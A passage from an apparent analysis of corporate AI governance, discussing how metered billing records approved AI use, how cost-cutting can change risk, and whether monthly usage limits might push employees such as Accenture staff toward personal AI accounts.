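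Metered billing gives firms a better record of approved use. Finance staff can see charges by provider in products such as the dashboard Ramp launched in July, and a more detailed invoice may identify the account and the model. A company could compare these charges with its register of AI uses and question any team that has charges but no entry. This would work even for a 50-cent charge if the company looked for missing entries and not just large sums.

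Evident reports that executives can see how much money they are spending, but often can't find out which model or use caused a sudden increase. A token count also doesn't show whether an employee processed 200 CVs or 200 recipes of the same length. Somebody still has to ask the employee or examine the content to answer the questions in the last column.

Measures that save money can raise or lower risk. If Apple employees switch to models on their own devices, their data no longer goes to an outside supplier, but the company also loses the billing record of their use. If a company replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one, earlier tests of accuracy may no longer apply. A team that tested 50 customer emails written by the old model should repeat the test with the new one, but finance staff may not know to tell them.

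### Whether limits send staff back to personal accounts

A monthly limit could reverse some of the movement from personal accounts to approved ones that Netskope recorded in 2025. Suppose an employee values a tool at $20 a day and uses up the monthly allowance with ten working days left. By waiting until next month, the employee loses $200 of value. A personal subscription costs $20, and the 5% chance of a $1,000 penalty assumed earlier adds an expected $50. The employee would therefore gain by paying for the personal account, since the expected total of $70 is less than the $200 lost by waiting.

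There appears to be no direct evidence yet that employees are moving to personal accounts. The Accenture employees in Cox's report were trying to get Premium accounts, and one complained about the effect on project costs. One had lost access to Claude completely. The report mentions nobody who had switched to a personal account, although an employee who had would be unlikely to announce it in a company chat.

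Such a move is less likely than the calculation suggests, partly because employees can often switch to a cheaper approved model. An Uber engineer who reaches the limit on one coding tool can continue with another. Coding agents are also most useful when they can read the company's code, which may be hard to connect to a personal account without the company noticing. A consultant who only wants to turn a PDF into slides doesn't need that access, and a free chatbot may be good enough.

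Accenture could check whether the new charges pushed staff to personal accounts by comparing personal-account use on its network before and after October 1, for staff on the General and Premium plans. A larger rise among General users would suggest that they had, though the two groups probably do different work. The company would also need an anonymous survey to cover phones and home computers. Its Claude bill alone would be misleading, because spending falls by the same amount whether an employee drops a wasteful task or moves it to a personal account.
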